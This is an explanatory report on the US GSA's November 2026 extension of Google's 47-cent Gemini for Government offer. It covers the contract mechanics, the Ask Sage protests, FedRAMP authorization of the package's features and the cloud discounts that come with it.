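# Google's November 2026 extension of its 47-cent Gemini for Government deal with the US General Services Administration

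## What was extended in November 2026

Gemini for Government is a package of AI tools that Google sells to US federal agencies. It combines Google's Gemini models with a search tool, the document assistant NotebookLM and AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps on a user's behalf. Under an August 2025 agreement, an agency pays $0.47 in total, not per employee, for a year of use. Google made the agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, as part of a GSA purchasing programme called OneGov. The offer was due to end on Sunday, November 15, 2026. Two days later, on Tuesday, November 17, an update to a GSA website moved the end date to February 28, 2027.

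The trade outlet FedScoop reported the change a day later in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. GSA did not immediately respond to FedScoop's request for comment, and Google declined to comment. The same thing had happened in September, when GSA first extended the offer, according to FedScoop's *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Neither party appears to have explained the November extension since.

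The closest thing to a reason for the extension is in a September 2026 press release about another supplier, OpenAI, in which GSA said it is "renewing agreements where appropriate" as offers expire. That policy covers the whole programme and does not explain why Google's offer was extended by 105 days while OpenAI's was replaced by a new deal running to the end of 2028.

As far as the public listing shows, only the date changed. FedScoop described the same $0.47 price in November as in September, and the same 20% discount on Google's own cloud services. It is less clear whether the date limits ordering or the price itself. *Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov*, a purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft, put the price at $0.47 "for one year" and separately gave September 30, 2026 as the last day of availability. That suggests a deadline for ordering, after which an agency keeps the product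 for the rest of its twelve months. GSA's current shorthand, "$0.47 per agency until Feb 2027", could as easily mean that the price itself ends then, and only the wording of the contract can settle the question.

### What GSA does, and what OneGov changes

GSA is the landlord and purchasing office for much of the federal government. It manages more than 360 million square feet of rentable space and says it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services through federal contracts. For software, GSA usually negotiates a contract with a price list, and other agencies' staff place their own orders from it.

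For decades this left agencies to do much of their own bargaining. They negotiated separate contracts for the same software and often paid different prices for it, as FedScoop reported in *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. They usually dealt with resellers, and the discount depended on the leverage of one agency or one order. Heather Stier, a GSA adviser on technology purchasing, told a conference in December 2025 that this fragmentation "drives up costs, slows modernization, and makes it hard to manage risks". GSA says it can see the price gaps in government-wide spending data and in reviews of individual orders.

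Under OneGov, which GSA launched on April 29, 2025, GSA negotiates a price and terms with a product's maker, and every federal agency, whatever its size, can then order on those terms. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, has argued for this approach, asking whether it was better for 50 agencies to negotiate for similar services or for one to do so on behalf of all. His agency had used OneGov for Amazon's cloud services, so he was praising the purchasing method rather than Gemini. By August 2026, GSA was listing 23 such discounts on its *OneGov IT* page, for products ranging from firewalls to electronic signatures.

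An agency can still negotiate a lower price than the OneGov one on its own order, and it must still follow the normal federal ordering rules, including the requirement to obtain quotes. GSA tells agencies that want Gemini for Government to contact a reseller. It says it aims to deal directly with the companies that make the products, but acknowledges that many of its early "limited-time offers" (temporary OneGov discounts) run through resellers. It calls this a deliberate transition period.

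GSA cites two policies as grounds for the Google deal. The older is *Executive Order 14271* (2025), which President Trump signed on April 15, two weeks before OneGov began. It directs agencies to buy commercially available products and services "to the maximum extent practicable". It gave contracting officers 60 days to review open solicitations for anything custom-built, and it requires them to support each such purchase with market research and a price analysis. A senior official must then approve or refuse the purchase in writing. The order does not mention AI, set prices or name suppliers, and its general preference for commercial products would cover Gemini at 47 cents or at full price.

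America's AI Action Plan, which the administration published in July 2025, bears more directly on the deal. It calls for the government to adopt AI faster and for GSA to lead the creation of an "AI procurement toolbox" that would make agencies' adoption of AI models more uniform, according to Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025). In the Gemini announcement a month later, Josh Gruenbaum, then head of GSA's purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, said that GSA was "delivering on the President's AI Action Plan". A very low price supports faster adoption because an agency can try the product without finding money for it. Neither policy explains why Google agreed to the price.

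### The dates of the deal

Google's arrangements with GSA began with a discount on Google Workspace, the company's suite of email, documents and video meetings. The discount came 19 days before OneGov had a name.

| Date | Event | End date set |
|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2025 | GSA announces 71% off Google Workspace | September 30, 2025 |
| August 21, 2025 | GSA announces Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency | "through 2026" in the press release; September 30, 2026 in GSA's later listing |
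| September 29, 2026 | First extension of the Gemini offer | November 15, 2026 (46 more days) |
| November 17, 2026 | Second extension, two days after the offer lapsed | February 28, 2027 (105 more days) |

The Workspace deal set the pattern for the Gemini deal. GSA announced the Workspace discount as a temporary cut from its existing contract price, open to every federal agency regardless of order size, and said Google would now treat the government as a single customer. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said the company was eager to bring its technology "to more federal customers". Her remark comes from a press release about Workspace, but it is one of the few statements of Google's aims on record.

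Google has also kept its Workspace discount past the original deadline of September 2025. In August 2026, GSA was still listing Workspace at 67% off, a somewhat smaller discount than the original, until December 31, 2026. This is one precedent for extending a temporary price, but it is a weak guide to what will happen to Gemini. Google can keep offering 67% off more or less indefinitely because the customer still pays a real price, whereas 47 cents is only a nominal one.

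GSA gave two different end dates for the original Gemini offer. Its August 2025 press release called the offer valid "through 2026", and news reports such as Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform* repeated this. GSA's own listing later gave September 30, 2026, as did the reseller Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*. The most likely explanation is that GSA meant the federal fiscal year 2026, which ended on that date. But GSA didn't specify this in the press release, and an ordinary reader would have assumed the offer ran through December.

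How much time the extensions added depends on the original end date. If the offer was originally due to end on September 30, the two extensions together added 151 days. If GSA had promised all of calendar 2026, the first extension added nothing and the second added only 59 days. The September date is better supported, because buyers saw it when they went to place an order, and because an extension to mid-November would have made no sense if the offer already ran through December.

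### How the offer came to lapse and return

By late summer 2026, three of OneGov's AI offers were due to expire on September 30: Google's for Gemini, OpenAI's for ChatGPT and Anthropic's for Claude. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, told an industry forum in August that some companies had already agreed to extend their offers and others were looking at new ones. She said GSA would consider what made sense for the government and "what may not have taken flight so much". She did not identify the companies in either group, but said prices would "eventually increase" (FedScoop, *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*).

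OpenAI agreed in September to a discounted price based on usage, as FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by one month, to October 31, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. It has since moved to a usage-based discount too. Google was the last of the three suppliers to act, first extending its deal on September 29, one day before it was due to expire.

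Google and GSA had plenty of dealings during the 46 days that followed. America.gov, a new government portal that answers plain-language questions about federal services, had opened on September 29 using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. On October 20 Google announced Gemini for government services, a product for work such as procurement support, document intake and interpreting policy. GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, spoke at the Google event where company executives promoted it. He described his first year at the agency as one of "experimentation", meant to get people comfortable, and declined to say what would come next. FedScoop noted in *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* that the $0.47 offer was still due to end on November 15. No public document connects the portal or the new product to the extension.

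The deal lapsed on November 15, a Sunday. Only one full working day passed before an update reversed the lapse, so probably few agencies noticed. The gap suggests that either the renewal was settled late or somebody was slow to update a web page, but outsiders can't tell which.

Google's two short extensions, of six and a half weeks and fifteen weeks, also don't match the plans GSA had described. In an April 2026 speech reported in MeriTalk's *GSA’s OneGov Deals Headed Toward Long-Term, Scalable Programs*, GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said that the agency was turning its first OneGov deals into "longer term, scalable programs" and that announcements would follow over the next six to nine months, a period that ends around January 2027. OpenAI's new deal does fit that description. One possibility is that GSA and Google are still negotiating a replacement and have twice needed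 more time. Smeltzer's remarks in August make this plausible, since she described extensions and new offers as two possible outcomes of the same talks, but it remains a guess. Google may equally be content to leave the cheap offer open a little longer while more agencies take it up, and GSA has no obvious reason to rush to end such a low price.

### GSA's price list after the extension

The most recent official record of the deal is GSA's *Buy SI* page, last updated on November 25, 2026. It lists Gemini for Government at "$0.47 per agency until Feb 2027", for federal agencies only, and does not explain the new date. Of the three offers that were due to end in September, only Google's is still listed at its original price. GSA still cites the AI Action Plan on the page, and now also cites two 2025 memoranda on the use and purchase of AI. The memoranda come from the Office of Management and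 Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

The page uses "SI" because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence" and "AI". AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field, but the order gives SI the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The order therefore relabeled Gemini for Government without changing what the product does. The Hindustan Times printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. MeriTalk reported that Trump explained the change in a speech to the United Nations a week before the order, saying the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

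Agencies do not have to rewrite contracts or other documents that they issued before the order, so both names remain in use. GSA's page advises buyers to consult their "Chief SI Officer", but the price table that contains the Gemini offer still has the heading "Available AI Solutions and Pricing". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports the same mixture at the State and Energy departments, although officials had mostly complied. Anyone tracing the Google deal through government records will need to search for both terms, because the 2025 announcement refers only to AI and the page that now lists the price has SI in its title.

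## How the 47-cent price is written into a government contract

An agency that wants Gemini for Government at 47 cents normally buys it from the reseller Carahsoft, not from Google. Carahsoft holds one of GSA's long-term price-list contracts, known as schedule contracts, and the 47-cent price is one line on its list. GSA and Google first agree on an offer, and GSA and Carahsoft then change the price list. After that, an agency places an order and the companies set up the service.

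### From an offer to a line on a price list

A technology maker that wants to join OneGov sends GSA a spreadsheet of its products and proposes a promotional price. GSA asks makers to check first that they can maintain a schedule contract, but a maker without one can sell through a company that has one. GSA says it judges the proposed price against government spending data, past prices and market research. Once GSA and the maker agree on a limited-time offer, the price has to be put in a contract before anyone can buy.

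Much of what the public knows about the next step comes from challenges by Ask Sage, a rival AI company, to OpenAI's and Anthropic's $1 offers. Ask Sage brought them before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and also rules on protests about federal contracts. In the OpenAI case, GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GSA explained that it had added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's schedule contract, number 47QSWA18D008F, in June 2024 and later modified the contract's price list to create the $1 price. According to the Anthropic decision, also titled *Ask Sage, Inc* (GAO, 2025), GSA added Claude through one contract modification in July 2025 and the $1 price through a later one.

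Changes like these are routine. Carahsoft's contract covers products from more than 300 companies, and the modification numbers cited in the two cases run from PS-0710 in June 2024 to PS-1133 in July 2025. If GSA numbers modifications in sequence, it modified this contract about once a day during that period.

No public document gives the number of the modification that added Google's price. But the reseller Carahsoft's purchase guide, *New! Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov*, lists the offer as item GEM-GOV-PROMO on the same contract, so GSA almost certainly used the same method. The two extensions were probably made by modification too. If so, the November 17 website update was only the public notice of a change made in the contract.

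### Why the sale runs through a reseller

GSA wants to deal directly with makers, but in the Gemini deal a reseller, Carahsoft, is responsible to the government for price and performance. GSA calls such arrangements transitional and says resellers are useful because they handle payment terms, logistics, compliance and staff with security clearances.

Speed is probably another, simpler reason. Carahsoft's contract already existed, and revising a price list is much faster than negotiating a new contract. GSA added Claude to the contract in July 2025 and announced the $1 price on August 12.

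OpenAI has since replaced this arrangement. Its September 2026 deal lets agencies buy from OpenAI directly, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces, FedScoop reported. Google made no similar announcement with its extensions.

It is less clear whether an agency can get the 47-cent price outside the schedule. Carahsoft describes the promotion as available "exclusively on the GSA schedule". But *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2025), a post on Carahsoft's blog, says Google could match the discount on other government contracts. Both can be true if the promotional item is only on the schedule but Google can offer the same price elsewhere. Birgit Smeltzer, the GSA official who previewed the extensions in August, said some agencies had used OneGov deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, according to FedScoop. A count of schedule orders may therefore miss some users,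 though she didn't say which agencies or suppliers were involved.

### Placing the order

Agencies must still follow ordering rules when they buy through OneGov. GSA refers them to "FAR 8.4", the part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that covers schedule orders. Agencies must get quotes and document that sellers had a fair opportunity to compete.

The reference to FAR 8.4 is somewhat out of date. On November 3, 2025, GSA moved the detailed ordering rules into subpart 538.71 of its own regulation. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, approved the move as a class deviation, an authorized departure from the published regulation. *Federal Supply Schedule (FSS) Program Ordering Procedures* (Koses, 2025) still requires agencies to seek at least three quotes for purchases above the micro-purchase threshold, a ceiling in the thousands of dollars below which simpler rules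 apply. Agencies must also briefly explain their choice and justify any purchase made without competition. But Calhoun and Tekus (2026), in *Updates to MAS Ordering Procedures*, told buyers that they no longer need formal evaluation plans or scoring and should simply choose the best value.

The change may soon be permanent. The council that writes the FAR proposed a rule to make it so on September 18, 2026, and GSA proposed a matching rule four days later, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Comments on the council's proposal closed in October, and the council gave no date for a final rule.

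For Gemini, the threshold matters more than where the rules appear. A 47-cent order falls far below it, so an agency can order from any schedule contractor that can meet its need. The older FAR text, *Ordering procedures for supplies, and services not requiring a statement of work*, has the same rule but adds that agencies should try to spread such orders among contractors. The agency also doesn't have to decide whether 47 cents is a fair price, because GSA has already determined that all schedule prices are fair. GSA's general guidance therefore makes the purchase sound harder than the rules seem to require, though an agency's own policies may demand more. An order that also includes paid cloud services, or options to renew at the later per-user price, could be large enough to need three quotes.

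An agency may never have to invite a rival to bid. GSA says that OneGov agreements come from "competitive, FAR-based processes" and that competition continues when agencies place orders. But it set the ChatGPT and Claude prices by changing an existing contract, and a 47-cent order needs no competing quotes. A department could give all its staff an AI suite this way. A careful one would still compare products first, but the price removes the usual requirement to do so.

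Under the new rules, an agency can add items that are not on the price list if they are incidental to the order and the agency checks their price itself. Calhoun and Tekus noted that GSA had dropped an earlier percentage limit on such items. That limit would have restricted the extras on a 47-cent order to pennies. Now the agency must show that the extras are not the order's main purpose, even though almost any paid extra will cost more than Gemini.

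An agency that already has a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for repeated orders under a GSA schedule contract, can also use it to get the promotion. The agency must then confirm every year that the agreement is still the best value. Alternatively, an agency can authorize one of its contractors in writing to order through OneGov, at OneGov prices, when the purchase supports the contractor's government work.

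### What one order covers

The 47 cents pays for a standard environment with 1,000 users. Google adds further users at no cost during the promotion, so a department with 50,000 employees pays the same as a commission with 300.

In 2025, Carahsoft described 1,000 users as the "standard provisioning". *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2026), an updated post under the same title, described the offer as "requiring a baseline of 1,000 licenses". The difference does not affect the bill while the price is flat. It could matter to a small agency later if Google expected the agency to renew all 1,000 licenses at a per-user price, but this is not in the published terms.

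GSA prices Gemini "per agency" without defining "agency", whereas its price for xAI's Grok is per "department, agency, or bureau". The definition could decide whether a bureau can place its own Gemini order or has to wait for its parent department.

Existing Google customers can use the promotion until it expires. After an agency places an order, Carahsoft handles requests to set up the service. The price includes training materials and configuration of a "landing zone", a secured section of Google's cloud where the agency's tools run.

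### A deadline for ordering or an end to the price

In August 2026, GSA was listing Gemini at "$0.47 per agency for 12 months" beside a separate expiry date, which is now February 28, 2027. That date could be the last day to order, in which case each agency gets its own 12 months from the day it buys. Or it could be the last day of the 47-cent price for every agency, whenever it ordered, in which case "12 months" only roughly describes the length of the offer. The original offer ran about 13 months, from August 21, 2025 to September 30, 2026. For an agency that ordered at the start, the two readings originally gave nearly the same end date, but the extensions have widened the gap.

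The difference is now large, as two hypothetical agencies show:

| Agency | If February 28, 2027 is the last day to order | If February 28, 2027 is the last day of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Orders on February 1, 2027 | 47 cents covers use through January 31, 2028 | 47 cents covers 28 days |
| Ordered on September 15, 2025 | The price ended on September 14, 2026, unless the agency can order again | The price continues to February 28, 2027, more than 17 months after the order |

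Late buyers do much better if the date is a deadline for ordering, while early buyers do better if it is the day the price ends for every agency. For agencies already using Gemini, the extension may therefore have been worth nothing in the first case and a great deal in the second.

The published terms suggest that an early buyer could not escape the problem by ordering a second time. Khalsa wrote in August 2026 that the price applied to "the first 12 months", which sounds like once per agency. Carahsoft says that existing customers can use the promotion, but it is referring to existing Google customers in general, many of whom may never have had the 47-cent offer. It also tells buyers that they "must renew at a per user price" when the promotional period ends. Google could still allow a second order.

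GSA's own listing is the best evidence for an ordering deadline. It gives both a 12-month term and an expiry date, which makes most sense if agencies must order by that date and then keep the price for 12 months. GSA described an offer from the storage company Box in the same way, with a "12-month term" and an expiry date of August 13, 2026. On August 18, 2026, Khalsa wrote in a post that customers could "purchase" Gemini through September 30 and would get "one full year" at 47 cents, which would have been badly misleading if every buyer's price ended six weeks later. FedScoop still described the price as covering one year when it reported the November extension.

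Other wording supports reading the end date as the end of the price itself, not just a deadline for ordering. Carahsoft says Google offered the bundle "at $0.47 per agency through September 30th, 2026", and makes extra users free only "during promotional period". Khalsa himself wrote that the package, including the 47-cent rate, "expires strictly" on that date. GSA's current listing also gives an end date without mentioning 12 months. GSA says it renews OneGov offers to ensure "continued access" to AI tools, but extending only an ordering deadline would do little for the earliest Gemini users, whose 12 months had already run out by November.

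An ordering deadline still looks more likely than a shared window. "Promotional period" could easily mean each customer's own 12 months, while "one full year" in an August advertisement is hard to explain any other way. The November lapse also supports this reading, though weakly. Under a shared window, the price would have ended for every agency on November 15 and returned two days later, and there were no reports of an interruption. The evidence is weak because Google would have had little reason to cut off customers that quickly in any case.

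Public web pages are an unreliable source for the exact terms. Carahsoft was still advertising the September 30 deadline in October, after the first extension. GSA keeps the latest details of each agreement in a discount sheet that only logged-in government users can open. An agency ordering in February could avoid much of the uncertainty by getting Carahsoft to write the start and end dates of the 47-cent price into the order.

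### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company, has sold its own AI products through Carahsoft's schedule contract since September 2024. On August 15, 2025, it protested to GAO against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers, mainly over price. *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) summarized the argument that commercial AI platforms usually cost $20 to $35 per user per month. At that rate, 1,000 users would cost $240,000 to $420,000 a year. Ask Sage argued that a $1 price broke the rules on commercial pricing, and that a nearly free first year with no clear price for later years would weaken future competition and risk lock-in.

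The company also claimed that the offers misled agencies about actual costs and capabilities, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). The company said the products did not meet federal security requirements, and that selling them through Carahsoft contradicted GSA's aim of dealing directly with makers.

The complaint about prices in later years seems stronger than the one about the first year's price. Fair-pricing rules mainly protect the government from paying too much, and it can hardly overpay at $1. How much an agency will owe once its staff depend on the product is a more serious question, but the protests never reached it.

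GAO dismissed both cases on December 18, 2025, without ruling on any of these claims. By law, it reviews how agencies ask for bids and award contracts. It generally doesn't review later changes to a contract, which it treats as "contract administration", a matter for the agency and its contractor. GSA argued that the $1 prices were changes of this kind, and GAO agreed. Ask Sage had itself requested termination of the part of Carahsoft's contract that covered the $1 arrangement.

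Ask Sage then invoked an exception that lets GAO review a modification if it goes beyond the scope of the original contract, because the government would otherwise have had to open the new work to competition. The company argued that the $1 offers were a "material" expansion of Carahsoft's contract. GAO did not decide whether they were, because only an "interested party" can raise that argument, meaning a company that bid or might have bid for the contract and has a direct economic interest in it. GAO regarded Ask Sage as a supplier to Carahsoft, not a competitor for Carahsoft's contract. Ask Sage replied that it competed with OpenAI and Anthropic for sales through that contract. GAO accepted that the offers might hurt Ask Sage's sales but said that a supplier's interest was not direct enough.

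Nicolas Chaillan, Ask Sage's chief executive, blamed "exploitative loopholes", according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). He has a point about the result, though not necessarily about the law. Ask Sage had the most obvious commercial complaint but could not get a hearing, partly because it sold through the same reseller as its rivals.

Ask Sage also protested the Google deal. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports that Chaillan confirmed the protest on August 22, 2025, the day after GSA announced the 47-cent price. The protest raised the same basic issues, including a claim that the products lacked authorization under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. That claim looks weaker against Google, since GSA had announced that Google Cloud Platform products were authorized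 at FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest level for unclassified data.

GAO appears not to have published a ruling on this third protest. Bell wrote in September 2025 that Ask Sage had expanded its challenge to cover Gemini, and gave the docket number B-423827.1. But GAO's December decision under B-423827 deals only with Anthropic, and Washington Technology mentioned only the OpenAI and Anthropic rulings. Ask Sage may have withdrawn the protest, or GAO may have closed it without publishing a decision. A ruling would very probably have gone the same way as the other two, because Google's offer is on the same Carahsoft contract and Ask Sage's position would have been the same.

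### Whether anyone could challenge the extension

If GSA extended the Gemini offer by modifying Carahsoft's contract, GAO would presumably treat the extension as contract administration too. A new end date for an existing item is, if anything, a smaller change than the $1 prices were. A protester would have to show that the extension went beyond the contract's scope, which would be difficult because the contract already covers IT products from hundreds of companies.

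The protester would also have to be an interested party. A rival reseller that could hold such a contract would be better placed than Ask Sage, but it may have little to gain from challenging a 47-cent product. Other AI makers have the most to lose, but those that sell through Carahsoft face the same obstacle as Ask Sage.

GAO did not rule on the points that Ask Sage raised, so its decisions do not settle whether the extension is lawful on those points. The decisions also do not cover the orders that agencies place themselves. A 47-cent order needs no competing quotes, so there is little to protest. A renewal at a per-user price could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the agency would then have to seek three quotes or justify buying without competition. A rival with its own schedule contract that wanted that business would have a much better case than Ask Sage had.

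## What an agency receives and what it still pays for

An agency pays 47 cents for an AI application that runs on Google's cloud. It pays separately for much of what it might store, compute or build on that cloud, at discounted rates, and that bill grows with use.

### The tools and their names

Google has renamed several parts of the package since August 2025, so older descriptions are hard to match with the current product. The main application, formerly Google Agentspace, is now Gemini Enterprise, according to Android Central's *Google Agentspace makes way for Gemini Enterprise, a new AI workplace platform*. Carahsoft was still advertising it as Agentspace in October 2026. NotebookLM became Gemini Notebook in July 2026, though Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, described it as the same standalone product. Vertex AI, Google's platform for software developers, is now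 the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which is a separate product from Gemini Enterprise.

The newest Gemini model in Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* is Gemini 4 Argon. The guidance also lists seven Gemini 3 models, most of them lighter "Flash" versions. Google last reviewed the list on September 24, 2026, and may have added others since. Employees can choose between models themselves, but some models may not meet every security standard. An agency that must keep its data in the United States has to block any model that Google offers only through its global network.

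The same list includes 13 versions of Anthropic's Claude. Google calls all of these models "built-in", which suggests they come with the package, but it is unclear from the published terms whether the 47 cents covers the use of Claude. GSA lists Anthropic's own offer to agencies as a 40% discount on usage charges, so including Claude in the 47-cent price would be generous.

Enterprise search lets an employee search several of the agency's systems with one question, using two kinds of connector. A federated connector sends the question to the system that holds the data, such as Microsoft 365, Salesforce or Google Drive, and returns results without keeping a copy in Google's index. An ingestion connector copies the data into Google's cloud and searches the copy, which stays there until someone removes it.

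Gemini Notebook answers questions from a narrower set of documents that an employee loads, such as a policy manual and a few years of memos. The Deep Research agent takes a broader question, runs a series of searches and writes up the results. Khalsa described agencies using the two together to query and summarize policy archives when they answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public ask for government records. The Idea Generation agent proposes solutions to a problem.

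Employees can also make their own agents with Agent Designer by describing in plain language what the agent should do. Khalsa's examples are agents for scheduling, status reports and internal help desk questions. An agency can put its employees' agents in a gallery alongside those from Google and other companies, and Dahut (2025) said in *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* that administrators could control who uses each agent. The package also includes image and video generation, and a conversational tool for asking questions about data.

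Most of the uses Google suggests are fairly mundane. When the Defense Department adopted the product in December 2025, Google Cloud (2025) gave examples such as summarizing policy handbooks, drawing up compliance checklists and pulling key terms out of statements of work. These are jobs that many office workers do, so they suit a package with no charge for extra users.

### Which parts have security authorization

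GSA and Google both advertised the package with the words "FedRAMP High", but in August 2025 that label applied to only parts of it. FedRAMP High is for unclassified data, such as law enforcement or health records, that could do severe harm if it leaked or became unavailable. It requires 421 security controls, compared with 325 at the Moderate level below it, according to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP implementation guide*, and data must be stored in the United States or territories under its jurisdiction. FedRAMP authorizes cloud services, not individual models, so an agency using Gemini 4 Argon relies on the authorization of the service that runs it.

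In the original announcements, GSA claimed High authorization only for Google Cloud Platform products, and Dahut claimed it only for "security and compliance features". According to FedScoop's *Google’s ‘Gemini for Government’ offers AI platform to federal agencies*, a Google spokesperson said that the individual features had High authorization but that Google was still evaluating the full compliance strategy for the platform.

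Even the claim about individual features is hard to square with what Google published later. Agentspace did have High authorization before the deal, as Google Cloud noted around the time of its Next '25 conference. But that authorization covered only "an initial set of capabilities", according to ExecutiveBiz's *Google Agentspace Receives FedRAMP Certification*. Three months after the deal, the November 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* still had a short list of authorized features, without most of the tools in the announcement. The list was much longer by September 2026:

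| Feature | FedRAMP High, November 2025 | FedRAMP High, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model and uploading documents | Authorized | Authorized |
| Search of files in Google's cloud storage and database services | Authorized | Authorized |
| Search of Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Salesforce through federated connectors | Not on the list | Authorized |
| Deep Research | Not on the list | Authorized |
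| Agent Designer | Not on the list | Authorized |
| NotebookLM, now Gemini Notebook | Not on the list | Authorized, except audio and video overviews, infographics and slide decks |
| Image generation | Not on the list | Authorized with the Nano Banana model, but not with Imagen |
| Video generation with Veo | Not on the list | Not authorized |
| Idea Generation | Not on the list | Not on the list by name |

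A feature can be authorized in one Google product before it is authorized in another, which may be what the spokesperson meant, but Google has not explained the difference. Either way, an agency that ordered in autumn 2025 and used only the authorized features would have had a chat tool with document search and little else of the "complete AI platform" that Google had announced.

NotebookLM seems to have been one of the last major parts to qualify. Google Cloud still excluded it in a July 2026 list of authorized services. Khalsa, a reseller, described Gemini Notebook as part of a "FedRAMP High Capability Stack" in an August advertisement, so either the authorization came through in the three weeks after the July list or Khalsa advertised it too early. Google Cloud included NotebookLM in its September guidance, which it reviewed six days before the original offer was due to end.

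Video generation is the clearest gap. In GSA's announcement, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai named Veo among the tools agencies would get. Google now gives agencies instructions for turning Veo off, though it remains available by default. An agency might reasonably use it for a public training video that involves no sensitive data.

Google has also softened its advice on unauthorized features. In November 2025, Google Cloud told agencies that they "must" disable these where possible, and that using any they couldn't disable would put them out of compliance. By September 2026, it was saying that agencies "may need to" disable features, depending on how their own security staff assessed the risk.

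### Why the product is listed as both High and Low

Gemini for Government has a lower rating in FedRAMP's public directory than the advertisements suggest. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* entry shows a "Class B (Low)" certification dated January 21, 2026. The High rating appears in a separate entry, *Google Services (Google Cloud Platform Products and underlying Infrastructure)*, which dates from 2019 and covers Google's cloud as a whole. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* explains that the product is rated High as part of the wider cloud and Low on its own under FedRAMP 20x, a newer scheme that relies more on automated monitoring.

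FedRAMP explains that a class describes how much evidence about its security a company has committed to giving agencies, and how often. It doesn't measure how secure a product is, so the two ratings don't contradict each other. FedRAMP presumes that Class B is adequate for most low-impact systems, and for some moderate- and high-impact ones if the agency adds its own protections. It presumes that Class D, the class of Google's wider cloud, is adequate for most systems at any level. An agency with sensitive data would therefore want to rely on the wider cloud's authorization.

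Google requires agencies to put everything in a secured folder configured for FedRAMP High and to run the application in its US data centers. The agency must then connect authorized data sources, switch off the unauthorized features where it can, and train its staff not to use the rest. The 47-cent price includes help setting up the secured environment, but the agency's own officials still have to decide whether the result is safe enough for the data they plan to use.

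Features for defense users need a further review. As of September 2026, the Defense Information Systems Agency had yet to approve most of the newer ones, including Deep Research, Agent Designer and Gemini Notebook, at Impact Level 4, a Defense Department standard for sensitive unclassified data. But three months earlier, Moon (2026) wrote in *Gemini for Government* that military and civilian staff could already build agents with Agent Designer on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department may have accepted the risk itself or granted a separate approval.

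### What Google promises about agency data

Google promises not to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its products, on customers' data. Moon called this a "Data Privacy Guarantee" and listed no exceptions for Gemini for Government. For the new Gemini for Government Services, however, MeriTalk (2026) reported that Google promises not to train its base models on customer data "without consent". The two promises may amount to the same policy, but an agency would do well to check who can give consent and whether the contract defines it.

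The promise not to train on an agency's data does not prevent Google from storing it. Copies made by ingestion connectors stay in Google's cloud until the agency deletes them. The application can also log what users do, remember personal preferences and hold data in a cache, a temporary store that speeds up later requests. Google Cloud lists all three among the features that lack authorization and explains how to turn them off. An agency can hold its own encryption keys for many of Google's cloud services, which limits who can read the stored data.

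### The discounts on other Google services

The deal includes a 20% cloud discount off Google's list prices, which presumably does not apply to services that other companies sell through Google's cloud. In August 2026, GSA also listed 50% off certain egress charges, the fees for moving data out of Google's cloud. FedScoop did not mention the egress discount when it reported the November extension, but the discount probably continued, since it was part of the same listing.

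The discounts matter because an agency can easily start using paid services without meaning to. Gemini for Government relies on Cloud Storage, which holds files, and BigQuery, a database service for analyzing large amounts of data, and Google normally charges for both by use. Carahsoft's description of the package includes "storage and data indexing", so the 47 cents seems to cover some storage, but the purchase guide gives no amount. An agency that uses federated connectors to search its files where they already are should need less Google storage than one that copies them all over.

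A hypothetical benefits agency builds an agent to answer staff questions about old case files. It keeps scanned files in Cloud Storage, rents Google's servers to turn the scans into searchable text, and sends some results to a partner's system outside Google's cloud. The amounts below are illustrative round numbers, not Google's actual rates, and assume that none of the storage comes free with the package.

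| Service | List price per month | Discount | Agency pays per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | $2,000 | 20% | $1,600 |
| Computing | $6,000 | 20% | $4,800 |
| Moving data out | $1,000 | 50% | $500 |
| Total | $9,000 | 23% overall | $6,900 |

Over a year, this agency would pay $82,800 for cloud services and 47 cents for Gemini. If it doubled its files and the work done on them, the cloud bill would roughly double, but Gemini would still cost 47 cents. The discount saves the agency $25,200 a year, but only if it spends much more than that on cloud services. An agency that only uses the chat tool and searches documents in place might pay little or nothing beyond the 47 cents.

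GSA warns on its current buying page that usage costs "can grow quickly" and tells agencies to set limits and review their consumption regularly. The warning applies to AI services in general, but it is particularly relevant to Google's offer because the main product is almost free and the services underneath it are not.

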